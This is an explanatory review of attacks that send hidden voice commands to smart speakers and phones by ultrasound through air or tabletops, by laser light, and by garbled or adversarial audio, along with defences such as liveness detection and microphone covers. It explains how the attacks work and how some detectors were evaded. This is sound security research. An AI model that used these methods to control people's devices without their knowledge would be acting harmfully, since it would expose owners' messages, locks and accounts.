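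The attack worked on 17 phone models on a metal tabletop, according to Scientific American's *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects*. Qiben Yan, one of the researchers, told the magazine that an attacker could use it to have private messages read out, obtain passcodes or call the victim's friends. The researchers turned down the phone's volume so that the victim wouldn't hear its answers, and recorded them with a device hidden under the table (The Hacker News, 2020). The attacker can therefore carry on a conversation with the phone.

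Reported ranges for SurfingAttack differ greatly. The Hacker News gives 30 feet, or about 9 metres, while Schneier on Security's *Hacking Voice Assistants with Ultrasonic Waves* (2020) gives 43 centimetres through glass or wood. Different table materials may explain part of the gap. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on five materials, including steel, and found ranges between 45 and 110 centimetres. For an ordinary table, about a metre is therefore a safer estimate than 30 feet.

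Liu and colleagues argue that SurfingAttack overlooked dispersion. In air, all the frequencies in a command travel at practically the same speed. In a thin solid plate, by their formula, speed grows with the square root of frequency:

speed ∝ √f

A wave with twice the frequency travels about 1.4 times as fast, so parts of the command that leave the disc together reach the phone at different times. The speech becomes more distorted as the distance between the disc and the phone grows.

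In SUAD, the attacker sends a command through the table where the victim has put down a phone. The attacker uses microphones to estimate the phone's position from the sound it makes on the table. A model trained on recordings of sound passing through different materials then alters the command to offset most of the table's distortion. The command also imitates the owner's voice.

The researchers tested SUAD on six phones. Its median success rate in waking the assistant was above 89.8 percent, compared with at most 74 percent for SurfingAttack. For commands such as turning on the camera, SUAD's median rate was above 82.8 percent. At least half of the commands worked at distances of 113 to 158 centimetres, depending on the material. Objects on the table made little difference to SUAD, but the larger they were, the more they blocked DolphinAttack's ultrasound, which travels through the air.

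A thicker table weakened the attack. At the higher of two power levels, SUAD succeeded 84 percent of the time through a 10-millimetre wooden board and about 33 percent of the time through a 20-millimetre one. The training recordings covered the same materials as the tests, so an unfamiliar tabletop might lower the success rate.

These attacks require someone to hide equipment under the table beforehand. SciTechDaily reported that a soft tablecloth under the phone helps protect it from SurfingAttack, because vibration passes poorly from a hard surface into soft cloth. The results are for phones, which lie flat against the table. Many smart speakers have their microphones on top, farther from the vibrating surface, so they may be harder to attack this way.

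### Light that acts as sound

Microphones can also respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness of a laser beam in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the small opening that lets sound into a microphone. The microphone's voltage rose and fell with the brightness, as it would have with sound pressure.

This process doesn't need an ultrasonic carrier or a squared term. Suppose the brightness is L₀ + L₁v(t), where L₀ is a constant level and L₁ sets the size of the variation. The changing part of the microphone's output is then approximately kL₁v(t), where k is the microphone's sensitivity to light. In this simple model the output contains v but no v², so it lacks the residue that a detector could use to identify ultrasonic commands.

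Sugawara and colleagues opened a microphone and aimed the laser at its components to learn which part responds to light. The signal was strongest from the chip that converts the membrane's movement into a voltage. Light can produce an electric current in a chip through the photoelectric effect. The chip's signal disappeared after the researchers covered the chip with opaque resin. Light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably because it made the membrane vibrate. Alexander Graham Bell discovered this photoacoustic effect in 1880. The researchers think that a beam entering an intact microphone produces both effects.

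Researchers tested lasers on 17 devices, counting a test as successful only if the device recognised four commands correctly, three times in a row. From 30 centimetres, a Google Home responded to a laser with a tenth of the power that US rules allow for a laser pointer. A Samsung Galaxy S9 phone needed 12 times the limit, and most of the smart speakers fell between the two.

The researchers then controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres with a beam at the legal limit. The corridor was only that long, so the maximum range could be greater. The Google Home Mini, whose microphones are under fabric, had a range of only 20 metres even with the stronger laser. At that distance 39 of 40 commands succeeded, compared with 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

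In the most realistic test, the attackers aimed a laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 metres away. The beam passed through a closed double-glazed window, which stops ultrasound, and reached the microphones on top of the speaker at an angle. The command worked even though wind shook the laser.

The beam has to reach the microphone opening in a straight line, so moving the speaker away from the window or closing a thick curtain prevents the attack. Aiming is difficult at long range, so the researchers used a telephoto lens and watched the target through a telescope. Someone in the room might notice the spot of light, the speaker's indicator lights or its spoken reply. An invisible infrared beam also worked, but for safety reasons the team tried it only from about 30 centimetres.

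Sugawara and colleagues aimed light at just one of each device's several microphones. The devices still obeyed, which indicates that they did not require the signals from their microphones to agree. The researchers also found weaknesses in the protection of door locks, PINs and voice checks.

### Comparing the ranges

The distances in the table below are not directly comparable because the researchers defined success differently. Sugawara and colleagues required repeated success with every command, while the range for SUAD is the distance at which half the commands still worked. The maximum distances for DolphinAttack come without a success rate. Most tests also took place in quiet rooms with the sender pointed at the device.

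| Attack | Carrier | Range | Line of sight needed? | Devices tested | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack, Zhang and colleagues | Ultrasound in air | 2 to 175 cm; Echo 165 cm | Yes | 16 types, including an Echo | Range is short at low power |
| Song and Mittal | Ultrasound in air | Echo 2 m; phone 3 m | Not tested with obstacles | Echo and Android phone | More range takes much more power |
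| Roy and colleagues | Ultrasound in air, split among 61 loudspeakers | 7.6 m | Yes | Echo, iPhone and Samsung devices | Closed windows block it |
| MetaAttack, Ning and colleagues | Ultrasound in air, focused by a metamaterial | 8.85 m | Yes, though a passer-by has little effect | 12, including an Echo Dot | Walls and windows weaken it too much |
| NUIT, Xia and colleagues | Near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers | From a television, 3.5 m to an Echo Dot and 3.2 m to a Google Home | No | Phones, computers, tablets, watches and smart speakers | Needs a suitable loudspeaker at sufficient volume |
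| SurfingAttack | Ultrasound through a tabletop | 43 cm according to Schneier on Security; 30 feet according to The Hacker News | No | 17 phone models | Needs equipment under the table; soft cloth weakens it |
| SUAD, Liu and colleagues | Ultrasound through a tabletop | 113 to 158 cm | No | Six phones | Needs equipment under the table; thick boards weaken it |
| Light Commands, Sugawara and colleagues | Light of varying brightness | At least 110 m | Yes, but it can pass through glass | 17, including Echo and Google Home speakers | Needs precise aim at the microphone opening |

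## What an attack must overcome in a real room

A hidden command that works as a file on a researcher's computer can still fail in a living room. To control a smart speaker there, an attacker needs six things to happen:

1. The sound reaches the device loud enough.
2. It survives distortion by the loudspeaker, echoes and background noise.
3. It survives the device's own processing, which suppresses noise.
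4. It triggers the wake word.
5. The recogniser produces the right command, even though the attacker doesn't know how it works and its maker keeps changing it.
6. Nobody present notices and stops the attack.

An attack fails if any one condition isn't met, so it can be unlikely to succeed even when each condition is likely to hold. If each of the six conditions held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together about 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶).

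### Distance, echoes and noise

In 2016, phones could not identify speech from more than 3.5 metres away or at a signal-to-noise ratio below 5 decibels. Carlini and colleagues suspected that Google's recogniser was designed to discard distant sounds. The two limits are also related, because sound in open air loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A command 15 decibels above the background at 1 metre is 9 decibels above it at 2 metres and only 3 decibels above it at 4 metres. In a real room, reflections from the walls slow this decline but also blur the speech.

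Noise can defeat undisguised commands too. Wang and colleagues replayed wake words that users had registered, while adding white noise at different volumes. When the speech was at least 15 decibels louder than the noise, Google Home, Siri and Bixby all responded reliably. At 5 decibels louder, Google Home still woke 70 percent of the time, but Siri woke only 20 percent and Bixby never did. A hidden command is already distorted, so it would probably do worse.

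Abdullah and colleagues put the average American room at 11 by 16 feet, so opposite corners are almost 20 feet (6 metres) apart. Their 2020 survey lists no range over 2 metres for attacks with audible sound, although garbled commands had worked on phones from about 3 metres in 2016. Later attacks on audio-language models reached farther, up to 5 metres in Liu and colleagues' single attempts.

The survey lists 18 attacks and marks eight as having worked over the air. Abdullah and colleagues also emailed the researchers behind the attacks to ask about untested conditions. Several, including Carlini and Wagner, replied that they did not expect their attacks to work at a distance. Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings had fooled DeepSpeech every time when fed to it directly as audio files.

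### The same attacks on online services and real devices

In December 2023, Wang and colleagues published the most useful test of how these obstacles combine. They recreated earlier attacks and tried them on three online transcription services and five commercial assistants. They sent the services audio files and played the attacks to the assistants through a loudspeaker, which they placed half a metre from the microphone for garbled commands. The table shows the number of successes out of ten.

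| Attack | Google service | Amazon service | Microsoft service | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled, 2016 method | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Garbled by reversing short stretches | 9 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Garbled by speeding up | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *Devil's Whisper* (command in a song) | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
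| SMACK (altered rhythm and pitch) | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| SpecPatch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An attack designed for DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Commands garbled by the 2016 method succeeded in 28 of 30 tests on the online services but only 4 of 50 on the assistants. The *Devil's Whisper* commands succeeded in 22 of 30 tests on the online services and none of 50 on the assistants. An attacker who had tried these recordings only on Google's online service would not have known that they would fail on a Google Home.

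### Why the devices resisted

Wang and colleagues suggest three explanations. Sound loses quality on its way through the air, makers design assistants to ignore noisy audio so that they don't wake by accident, and processing on the device may remove the small changes that carry a hidden command.

*Devil's Whisper* also tested whether the music was simply drowning out the command. The researchers mixed a plain spoken command into the same music at the same power and played it over the air. The recognisers understood every recording, so ordinary speech could get through the room and the music even though the hidden changes could not.

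This test doesn't show whether those changes disappeared in the room or inside the device. A researcher could find out by recording the attack with an ordinary microphone and uploading the recording to the online service. If the service still recognised the command, the room would not be the cause. In a similar test in 2019, Abdullah's team played four garbled commands a foot from a microphone, and Google's recogniser understood them all. This suggests the device is the bigger obstacle for garbled commands, although the distance and the recognisers were different in 2023.

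The wake word also became harder to disguise. In 2016, phones recognised a garbled "OK Google" about as well as a plain one. In 2023, the recognisers that Wang and colleagues tested did not accurately recognise any garbled wake word. They did much better with longer phrases such as "turn on airplane mode", which provide more context than a wake word for filling in what is missing. An attacker could say the wake word plainly and garble only the command, but anyone nearby would then hear someone addressing the device.

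Siri and Bixby resisted the garbled commands best, but they were also the least sensitive assistants in the study and were hard to wake in a noisy place or from a distance. Part of their resistance therefore comes from rejecting any poor audio, including the owner's. This trade-off is difficult for smart speaker makers, because people expect to use a speaker from across a noisy kitchen.

SMACK did better on Google Home and Siri than any other attack, probably because it adds no noise for the device to remove or reject. But it can only make the recogniser produce words that sound like the original ones. In one example, "typhoon is coming" became "an iPhone is coming", which Bixby then corrected to something more plausible. To unlock a door this way, an attacker would need an innocent sentence that sounds very much like "unlock the front door".

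### How much the 2023 results can tell us

Ten recordings per test are too few for a precise success rate. If none of the ten works, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. SMACK's four successes on Google Home are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The Echo obeyed two garbled commands and the Google Home one, but that difference is too small to show that the Echo is easier to attack. But the overall gap between the online services and the devices is much too large to be due to chance.

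All the sound came from one model of loudspeaker. Apple and Samsung offer no public transcription service that an attacker could use to prepare recordings for Siri or Bixby. Wang and colleagues therefore reused *Devil's Whisper* recordings made for other systems, so the zeros for those two assistants show only that the recordings did not transfer.

The original *Devil's Whisper* study reported success with 98 percent of its commands, but a recording could count as a success by working on only 2 of 30 plays. If every recording worked that often and a researcher played ten of them once each, all ten would fail about half the time. If the researcher repeated this across Google Home, Echo and Cortana, all 30 attempts would fail about 13 percent of the time. The two studies' results are therefore closer than 98 percent and zero suggest, and both are compatible with an attack that seldom works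 on a single play.

The strength chosen for the hidden change also matters, and a small increase can make an attack that looked hopeless look effective. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) played *Devil's Whisper* recordings close to an Echo. At the software's default setting, 3 percent of the recordings woke the device, and after a small increase in strength, 83.5 percent did. This does not contradict the zeros from 2023, because waking an Echo is easier than making it carry out a command.

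Amazon and Google have also introduced new assistants since 2023, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. Some later attacks have succeeded on real devices, including ALIF on an Echo Dot in 2024 and Liu and colleagues' disguised speech on a Doubao phone in 2026. Neither study repeated the 2023 comparison on the new assistants, so its scores are a poor guide to how those assistants would perform.

### Attacking a recogniser from the outside

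The number of queries a black-box attack needs varies widely. The 2019 garbled commands took no more than ten, while *Devil's Whisper* took about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours, according to Abdullah and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that OCCAM, another attack on commercial services, can take up to 30,000. Services may charge for each query.

Querying a smart speaker directly would be much slower. If each attempt took ten seconds, 1,500 attempts would take a little over four hours and 30,000 would take three and a half days. Many query methods also need the probabilities that a recogniser gives to different transcriptions, but a speaker only acts, replies or does nothing.

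An attacker could avoid these difficulties if recordings made to fool one model also fooled another. Abdullah and colleagues tested this under conditions that should have favoured the attacker, training several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings. They used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 recordings that one copy transcribed as phrases such as "open the door". None of the other copies transcribed any of these recordings as the intended phrase, and the phrase was never among their ten most likely transcriptions. A second method produced about 240,000 recordings, and none of those transferred either.

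Even copies of a speech recognition model that started training from the same random values were not fooled by the same altered recordings. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out training. Each copy learns to transcribe normal speech well but ends up with slightly different boundaries between one transcription and another. An altered recording that only just crosses a boundary in one copy may not cross it in another.

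Attacks did transfer between models when the target phrase was very close to what the recogniser already heard. The researchers used the recogniser's second guess as the target, for example "Mary belittled a lamb" in place of "Mary had a little lamb". Faint changes to the recording transferred 6.5 percent of the time and stronger ones 40 percent. A stronger change probably pushes the recording further past the boundary between the two phrases, so it can still work on a model whose boundary is slightly different.

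Chen, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Devil's Whisper*, reached the opposite conclusion in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021). They report that recordings made to fool DeepSpeech also fooled commercial recognisers, including Microsoft's Bing service. They think transfer usually fails because the recordings contain only weak traces of the target phrase, not because of anything inherent in speech recognition.

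These findings are compatible, since Chen and colleagues show that suitable recordings can transfer, while the zeros from the DeepSpeech experiment show that standard methods don't produce such recordings by default. Both results suggest that stronger changes transfer better but are harder to hide. The 2023 trials are consistent with this, since the attack designed for DeepSpeech failed in all 80 tests on commercial systems.

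An attack made for one recogniser is more likely to work on another if their models are related. Songs with hidden commands made for the open recogniser Kaldi also worked on iFlytek's recogniser but failed on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek had adapted the same Kaldi model. If a company builds a private recogniser from a public one, attackers may therefore be able to develop their attacks on the public one.

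### Videos and phone calls

Attackers can overcome some physical obstacles by choosing how they deliver the sound. Carlini and colleagues mention streaming videos, ceiling speakers in offices and elevators, and other people's phones. A television may already be next to the smart speaker, so the attacker doesn't need to enter the house or bring any equipment.

An attacker who hides a command in a video can't choose the volume or position of the television, or know when someone will play the video. But an attacker who doesn't care which homes are affected can accept a low success rate. Suppose that people play the video a million times, that 5 percent of these plays happen close enough to a suitable speaker, and that the command works in 1 percent of those cases. It would still work 500 times. Those odds are too low for a burglar who wants to open one particular door. A widely watched video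 also gives many people a chance to notice something odd and report it.

A phone call lets the attacker choose both the victim and the moment. Wang and colleagues describe TAINT, a 2022 attack that sends altered audio over a phone line. The device may obey if the victim has the call or online meeting on a loudspeaker nearby. The line adds its own distortion, and lost data or delays can spoil the command. The victim is certain to be present and probably listening, so the command has to be well hidden.

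### An Echo that obeyed itself

*Alexa versus Alexa* removed the problem of distance altogether. Esposito and colleagues found that an Echo Dot would obey a command in audio that it was playing through its own loudspeaker, only centimetres from its microphones. They had two ways of getting the audio onto the device:

- A malicious skill, which is a third-party app for Alexa, could make the Echo play an internet radio station that the attacker controlled. This worked from anywhere and on many devices at once, but the user first had to open the skill.
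- Someone with brief access to the house could pair a phone or laptop with the Echo over Bluetooth. This took about 25 seconds and required no PIN. The attacker could reconnect later without pairing again. The researchers did so from outside three homes, through one or two walls, and gave commands in all three.

When the Echo detected the wake word in its own playback, it lowered the volume, which made the rest of the command harder to recognise. With the best synthetic voice at medium volume, the Echo almost always answered "What time is it?" but never managed to call a phone number. The researchers then found a flaw that kept the volume up during Bluetooth playback. With it, they switched lights off in 14 of 15 attempts, made calls in 11 of 15 and bought something in all five attempts. Nearby objects helped by reflecting sound towards the microphones, and 10 of the 18 Echo owners they surveyed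 kept the device near such objects.

These commands were ordinary synthetic speech, so anyone close enough could understand them. When the researchers tried *Devil's Whisper* recordings instead, no combination of song and strength produced a complete action from more than 2 percent of the recordings. Recordings that had worked once worked again only 15 percent of the time on average. Playing sound from the device itself solved the problem of distance but did not make hidden commands more reliable.

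Esposito and colleagues also tested whether people would notice. In three homes, everyone in the same room as the Echo heard the command and its reply. With a closed door in between, one person thought someone was talking outside the window. Nobody two or more rooms away could hear the words, though one person thought Alexa had said something. An attacker would therefore do better when people are asleep or elsewhere in the house.

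People who noticed something odd usually did not suspect an attack. After the Echo announced a new Bluetooth connection, half of the participants worked out what had happened, but none considered it malicious. In another test, a skill posing as Alexa intercepted all 41 of the participants' requests. Everyone noticed the slow replies and blamed a bug, and only one person restarted the device. The researchers had brought the Echo and told participants they were running usability tests, so the participants may have been more patient with it than with their own device.

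The researchers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. The public vulnerability record, which INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reproduces in *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), gives the self-command flaw a critical score of 9.8 out of 10. Esposito (2023), in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, says that between December 2021 and January 2022 Amazon blocked the radio attack as the researchers had demonstrated it. Amazon also blocked the method that had let the impostor skill stay open silently for more than an hour. In a statement to Threatpost, Amazon confirmed the fix for long silences and said it monitors live skills for malicious behaviour.

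HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself* says the Bluetooth method remained possible after the patch. *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (Loynds, July 2026) still describes it as a risk, but only from someone on the property. It also says there are no widely known, unpatched ways to take over current Alexa devices remotely. The remaining danger comes mainly from people who can get near the device. John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich told Threatpost that people facing domestic violence, whose attacker may live in the same home, are most at risk.

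### Obstacles that ultrasound and light avoid

Wang and colleagues found evidence that assistants resist attacks better than expected, but they did not test inaudible commands sent by ultrasound or light. The microphone turns these commands into something close to ordinary speech, so the attacker has much less need to know how the recogniser works. The wake word is also easier to trigger, because the attacker can use a normal recording of it.

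Nobody in the room hears an ultrasonic command, and filtering in software is less effective. Abdullah and colleagues point out that the command has already moved into the range of normal speech by the time the software receives it, though it may leave traces that a detector could find.

Distance, noise and closed windows limit ultrasonic attacks. Commands sent by light avoid echoes and loudspeaker distortion and pass through glass, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone opening.

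## Filtering out and detecting hidden commands

A smart speaker could reject hidden commands without knowing who sent them, because most differ from live speech in ways software can measure. A defender can distort the sound slightly so that the hidden command stops working, look for signs of an attack in the recording, or keep the attack from reaching the microphone.

### Degrading the input

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues tested a filter that makes every recording slightly worse by deleting some of its measurements at random. They applied it to 16,440 normal recordings and 27,589 garbled ones, without background noise, and sent the results to Google's recogniser.

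| Measurements kept | Garbled sentences transcribed correctly | Accuracy lost on normal speech |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.7% | None |
| 92% | 26.6% | About 1 percentage point |
| 80% | 7.5% | About 14 percentage points |

The filter works because garbling has already removed most of the detail that the recogniser doesn't need. Normal speech usually has more detail than the recogniser needs, but a mumbled request or one from across the room may not. A filter strong enough to stop nearly all garbled commands therefore also stops some of the owner's requests. If the filter kept 80 percent of the measurements, about one in seven requests that used to work would fail.

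Carlini and colleagues preferred the 92 percent setting, but almost two-thirds of the garbled sentences that worked without the filter still worked with it. An attacker can also repeat a command. If each play had an independent 26.6 percent chance of success, at least one of four would work 71 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some commands would fail every time. The random deletions make an attack harder to plan, since the attacker can't know in advance which parts of the sound will survive.

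### Classifiers and attackers who know about them

Carlini and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort recordings into normal and garbled. On recordings left out of the training, it detected 99.8 percent of the garbled commands and wrongly rejected 0.2 percent of the normal ones. At that rate, a family that makes 40 requests a day would have one wrongly refused about every 12 days.

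The garbled commands in this test came from the same black-box method as those in the training data. The classifier did worse on the white-box attack on Sphinx, which it had not seen in training, detecting only 69.3 percent of 51 commands. It still handled unfamiliar normal speech well, rejecting only 0.8 percent of 569 recordings of people with different accents.

Researchers later evaded other audio detectors by designing attacks specifically to get past them. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case. The detector transcribed the first part of a recording on its own and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. The two normally match, but they tend to differ in adversarial audio. Other researchers searched for changes to the audio that would also pass this comparison, and their recordings fooled the detector every time. The detector's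 designers had tested it against attackers who knew part of the defence, but the tests weren't thorough enough.

A high detection rate on existing attacks doesn't show that a defence will keep working once attackers know about it. Anyone can buy a smart speaker and try new sounds on it until one gets through. A convincing test has to include attacks designed by people who know how the defence works and are trying to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their defences came with no proof of security. They expected attackers to keep an advantage as long as people and machines process speech differently.

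### Checking whether the transcript is stable

WaveGuard, the defence that Hussain and colleagues developed, transcribes a recording twice, once as it arrived and once after altering it. Ordinary speech should produce nearly the same text both times. Adversarial audio depends on a precise change to the sound, so altering the recording often changes the transcript. WaveGuard flags the recording if

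CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

Here x is the recording, g(x) is the altered copy, C is the recogniser and t is a threshold. CER, the character error rate, is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

Suppose a person says "open the door" and the altered copy is transcribed as "open the doors". That is one edit in 14 characters, a rate of 0.07. If the command was hidden in instrumental music, the altered copy might produce no words. All 13 characters would then be missing, and the rate would be 1. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the spoken command and reject the one hidden in music.

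Hussain and colleagues tried several ways of altering the sound. Some reduce its precision, for instance by keeping fewer measurements per second and filling in the gaps. Others rebuild the sound from a compact description, much as the 2015 attackers did to garble commands. Two of the rebuilding methods worked best against an attacker who knew everything about the defence. One uses the sound's energy in mel bands, and the other uses linear prediction, which estimates each measurement from earlier ones.

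Wang and colleagues tested WaveGuard's methods independently in 2023. The table shows how many of ten attack recordings each method stopped from producing the attacker's text.

| Attack | Fewer measurements | Coarser rounding | Rebuilding from mel bands | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack designed for DeepSpeech | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| *Devil's Whisper* | 8 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| SpecPatch | 10 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
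| SMACK | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Linear prediction stopped only 2 of the 40 recordings, although Hussain and colleagues had found it among the most robust methods. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the stronger changes that attackers use for playback over the air. Keeping fewer measurements stopped 27 of the 40 and rebuilding from mel bands stopped 24, but both noticeably reduced audio quality. These results don't show how often the same alterations would change the transcript of an ordinary request and so cause a false alarm.

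None of the methods did well against SMACK, an attack that changes the rhythm and pitch of a spoken sentence. Altering the recording leaves most of those changes in place, so the recogniser still makes the same mistake.

Other defenders try to recover the original sound or make the recogniser more robust. AudioPure, described by Wang and colleagues, adds a little noise to a recording, then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and the attacker's change. In adversarial training, developers include attack recordings in the recogniser's training data. In one study, this lowered the success rate of attacks, but the recogniser became less accurate on ordinary speech and training took more than ten times as long as normal.

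### Telling a loudspeaker from a person

Most hidden commands come from a loudspeaker, so a device that could reliably recognise a live voice would stop them whatever they contained. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector that tells live voices from loudspeakers by how a sound's power is spread across frequencies. In one example, about 70 percent of the power in a live voice lay below 1 kilohertz. When a phone's loudspeaker played the speech, the same share was spread over frequencies up to about 4 kilohertz.

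Better loudspeakers distort sound less, so Void also counts and measures the peaks in power at low frequencies, because a live voice has more of them. It describes each recording with 97 numbers and uses a classifier to decide whether the sound came from a person or a loudspeaker.

Engineers at a large technology company told Ahmed and colleagues that a usable detector should add less than 100 milliseconds of delay and have an equal error rate of about 10 percent or lower. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector is as likely to accept a loudspeaker as to reject a live person. Ahmed and colleagues' detector, Void, took 35 milliseconds on a powerful server. A more accurate neural network, with an equal error rate of 7.4 percent on a public set of recordings, took 270 milliseconds.

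Void's accuracy depended heavily on the recordings. Its equal error rate was 0.3 percent on the researchers' own collection and 11.6 percent on the public set. In their own collection, the training and test recordings came from the same people and equipment, which made the task easier. Void's accuracy fell to 82 percent when they trained it on men's voices played through one model of loudspeaker and tested it on women's voices played through two others.

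Ahmed and colleagues also tested Void on hidden commands. It detected 99.7 percent of 1,250 garbled commands and all 311 ultrasonic commands that an Echo Dot had obeyed. To imitate an attacker who knew about Void, they adjusted the balance of frequencies in recordings to resemble a live voice. Void still caught 86 to 89 percent of these, but the team made the adjustments by hand. An attacker could instead use a computer to search for sounds that fool both Void and the recogniser.

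Wang and colleagues tested Void with an iPhone 13 Pro as the recording device. Void blocked all the *Devil's Whisper* and SpecPatch recordings and 80 percent of the SMACK ones. But it also rejected 23 percent of live human speech, so if a family made 40 requests a day, Void would refuse about nine. It accepted 26 percent of ordinary commands replayed through a loudspeaker. Making Void stricter would catch more of these replays but reject even more live speech.

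A smart speaker usually has a ring of microphones, which gives it an advantage over a single-microphone recorder. Sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time and strength, in a pattern that depends on the source. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a liveness detector for smart speakers. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses the circular array to derive a more accurate and reliable fingerprint of the speech.

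Other liveness detectors rely on sensors that suit a phone better than a smart speaker. *MagLive* (2024) uses changes in the magnetic field near a phone to tell people from loudspeakers, with an equal error rate of 0.77 percent. A loudspeaker's magnetic field weakens quickly with distance, so this method would be hard to use across a room.

Liveness detection might also reject every request from people who can't speak and use a speech synthesiser instead, because the synthesised voice comes from a loudspeaker.

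### Traces of ultrasound

When a microphone turns ultrasound into a command, the squaring that recovers the speech also leaves a residue. Apart from a constant and the overall volume, the recogniser receives

v + v²/2

where v is the spoken command. If v swings between 0.4 and −0.4, the result swings between 0.48 and −0.32. The peaks become taller and the troughs shallower because v² is never negative. A detector can measure this lopsidedness. It can also look for energy at very low frequencies, which squaring adds and normal speech mostly lacks.

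These traces vary from one microphone to another. In *METAGUARDIAN*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) played the same ultrasonic command 30 times to each of several devices and measured three features used by a 2018 detector. The features differed between devices by 17, 22 and 81 percent, so the detector classified the attack as legitimate speech on some phones, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a Pixel 8 Pro. Ning and colleagues cite this as a reason to protect the microphone physically. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by tuning the detector for each model, since it knows which microphones it uses.

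EarArray, described by Ning and colleagues, also detects ultrasound, by comparing when the signal arrives at different microphones. A laser attack leaves no squared residue, but it may reach only one microphone, so a similar comparison might expose it.

Detection also has to happen before the assistant acts. Liu and colleagues, whose SUAD attack works through tabletops, point out that a warning may come too late. Turning off the microphone when a detector finds an attack also stops the owner from using the assistant, so an attacker could disable the device by repeatedly triggering the detector.

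### Blocking an attack at the microphone

The most direct defence against ultrasound is to filter it out before it reaches the amplifier, where much of the unwanted squaring happens. Ning and colleagues explain that owners can't easily add such a filter because the microphone and amplifier are usually inside a closed chip. An external filter would need its own sensor and power supply. Manufacturers could instead choose microphones that respond less to ultrasound, like the one in the iPhone 6 Plus.

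In SUAD's defence, which Liu and colleagues published together with the attack, the phone's loudspeaker continuously plays a specially computed signal at 18 kilohertz. If an attacker sends a command on a 21-kilohertz carrier, the microphone mixes the two sounds and produces interference around 3 kilohertz, the difference between their frequencies. This interference falls within the range of speech and spoils the command. When nobody is sending ultrasound, the protective signal has no carrier to mix with and remains faint, high-pitched noise that the recogniser ignores.

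The researchers computed the signal by searching for interference that would make a recogniser get more than 70 percent of the characters wrong. They varied the attack's timing and carrier frequency during the search because a defender can't predict either. The defence blocked more than 98 percent of attempts to wake the phones with SUAD, SurfingAttack or DolphinAttack from 50 centimetres, and the phones still responded to normal wake words.

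Liu and colleagues tested this defence only on phones. A smart speaker would have to play the signal all day, and some children and many pets can hear 18 kilohertz. The defence also doesn't stop audible hidden commands, because they don't use an ultrasonic carrier.

MetaGuardian, which Ning and colleagues developed, is a 3D-printed cover for the microphone that needs no power or software. It combines three kinds of protection:

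- Three small cavities absorb ultrasound between 16 and 40 kilohertz. In a computer simulation, less than 15 percent got through.
- A coiled passage amplifies sounds between 2 and 4 kilohertz, where the researchers say adversarial audio often hides its changes. The extra strength distorts those changes.
- The opaque plastic blocks laser light.

The coiled passage most strongly amplifies the frequency f = c/(4L), where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the passage. With c at 343 metres per second and L at 28.5 millimetres, f is about 3 kilohertz. Ning and colleagues chose this range because they consider it less important for understanding speech than the frequencies below it.

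MetaGuardian was tested on five phones and four smart speakers, including a fifth-generation Echo Dot and a HomePod mini. It stopped every ultrasonic attack at the ranges reported in earlier studies and more than 93 percent from half a metre. It also stopped more than 97 percent of adversarial audio attacks from 10 centimetres. The devices still recognised all the normal commands from 20 volunteers.

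Some of the adversarial audio attacks that the MetaGuardian cover appeared to stop might have failed without it. Ning and colleagues counted failed attacks as successes for the cover, and gave the success rates from the original studies for comparison. But Wang and colleagues had found that *Devil's Whisper* failed in all 50 attempts on devices with no cover. For lasers, Ning's team measured how much light the cover blocked but did not try to send a command through it.

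Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the covers can be bulky and unattractive. Each one fits over a single microphone, so a smart speaker needs several. The covers could also interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as detecting when someone is nearby. Their fixed frequency ranges leave them vulnerable to an attacker who switches frequencies, and they can't stop electromagnetic interference that creates a false signal directly in the circuits.

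### What manufacturers have deployed

The sound processing that Amazon and Google advertise to understand speech better may also remove hidden commands. Wang and colleagues suspect that such processing defeated the *Devil's Whisper* attack on real devices, but they could not see inside the products to check.

It is less clear whether any smart speaker deliberately looks for attacks. Wang and colleagues write that smart speakers use their microphone arrays to detect replayed audio, but they don't name a product that does. In their tests, a Google Home woke reliably to recordings of its users played through a loudspeaker, so any liveness check it had did not stop a simple replay. Researchers from Samsung helped develop Void, but the published tests don't show whether Samsung uses it in Bixby.

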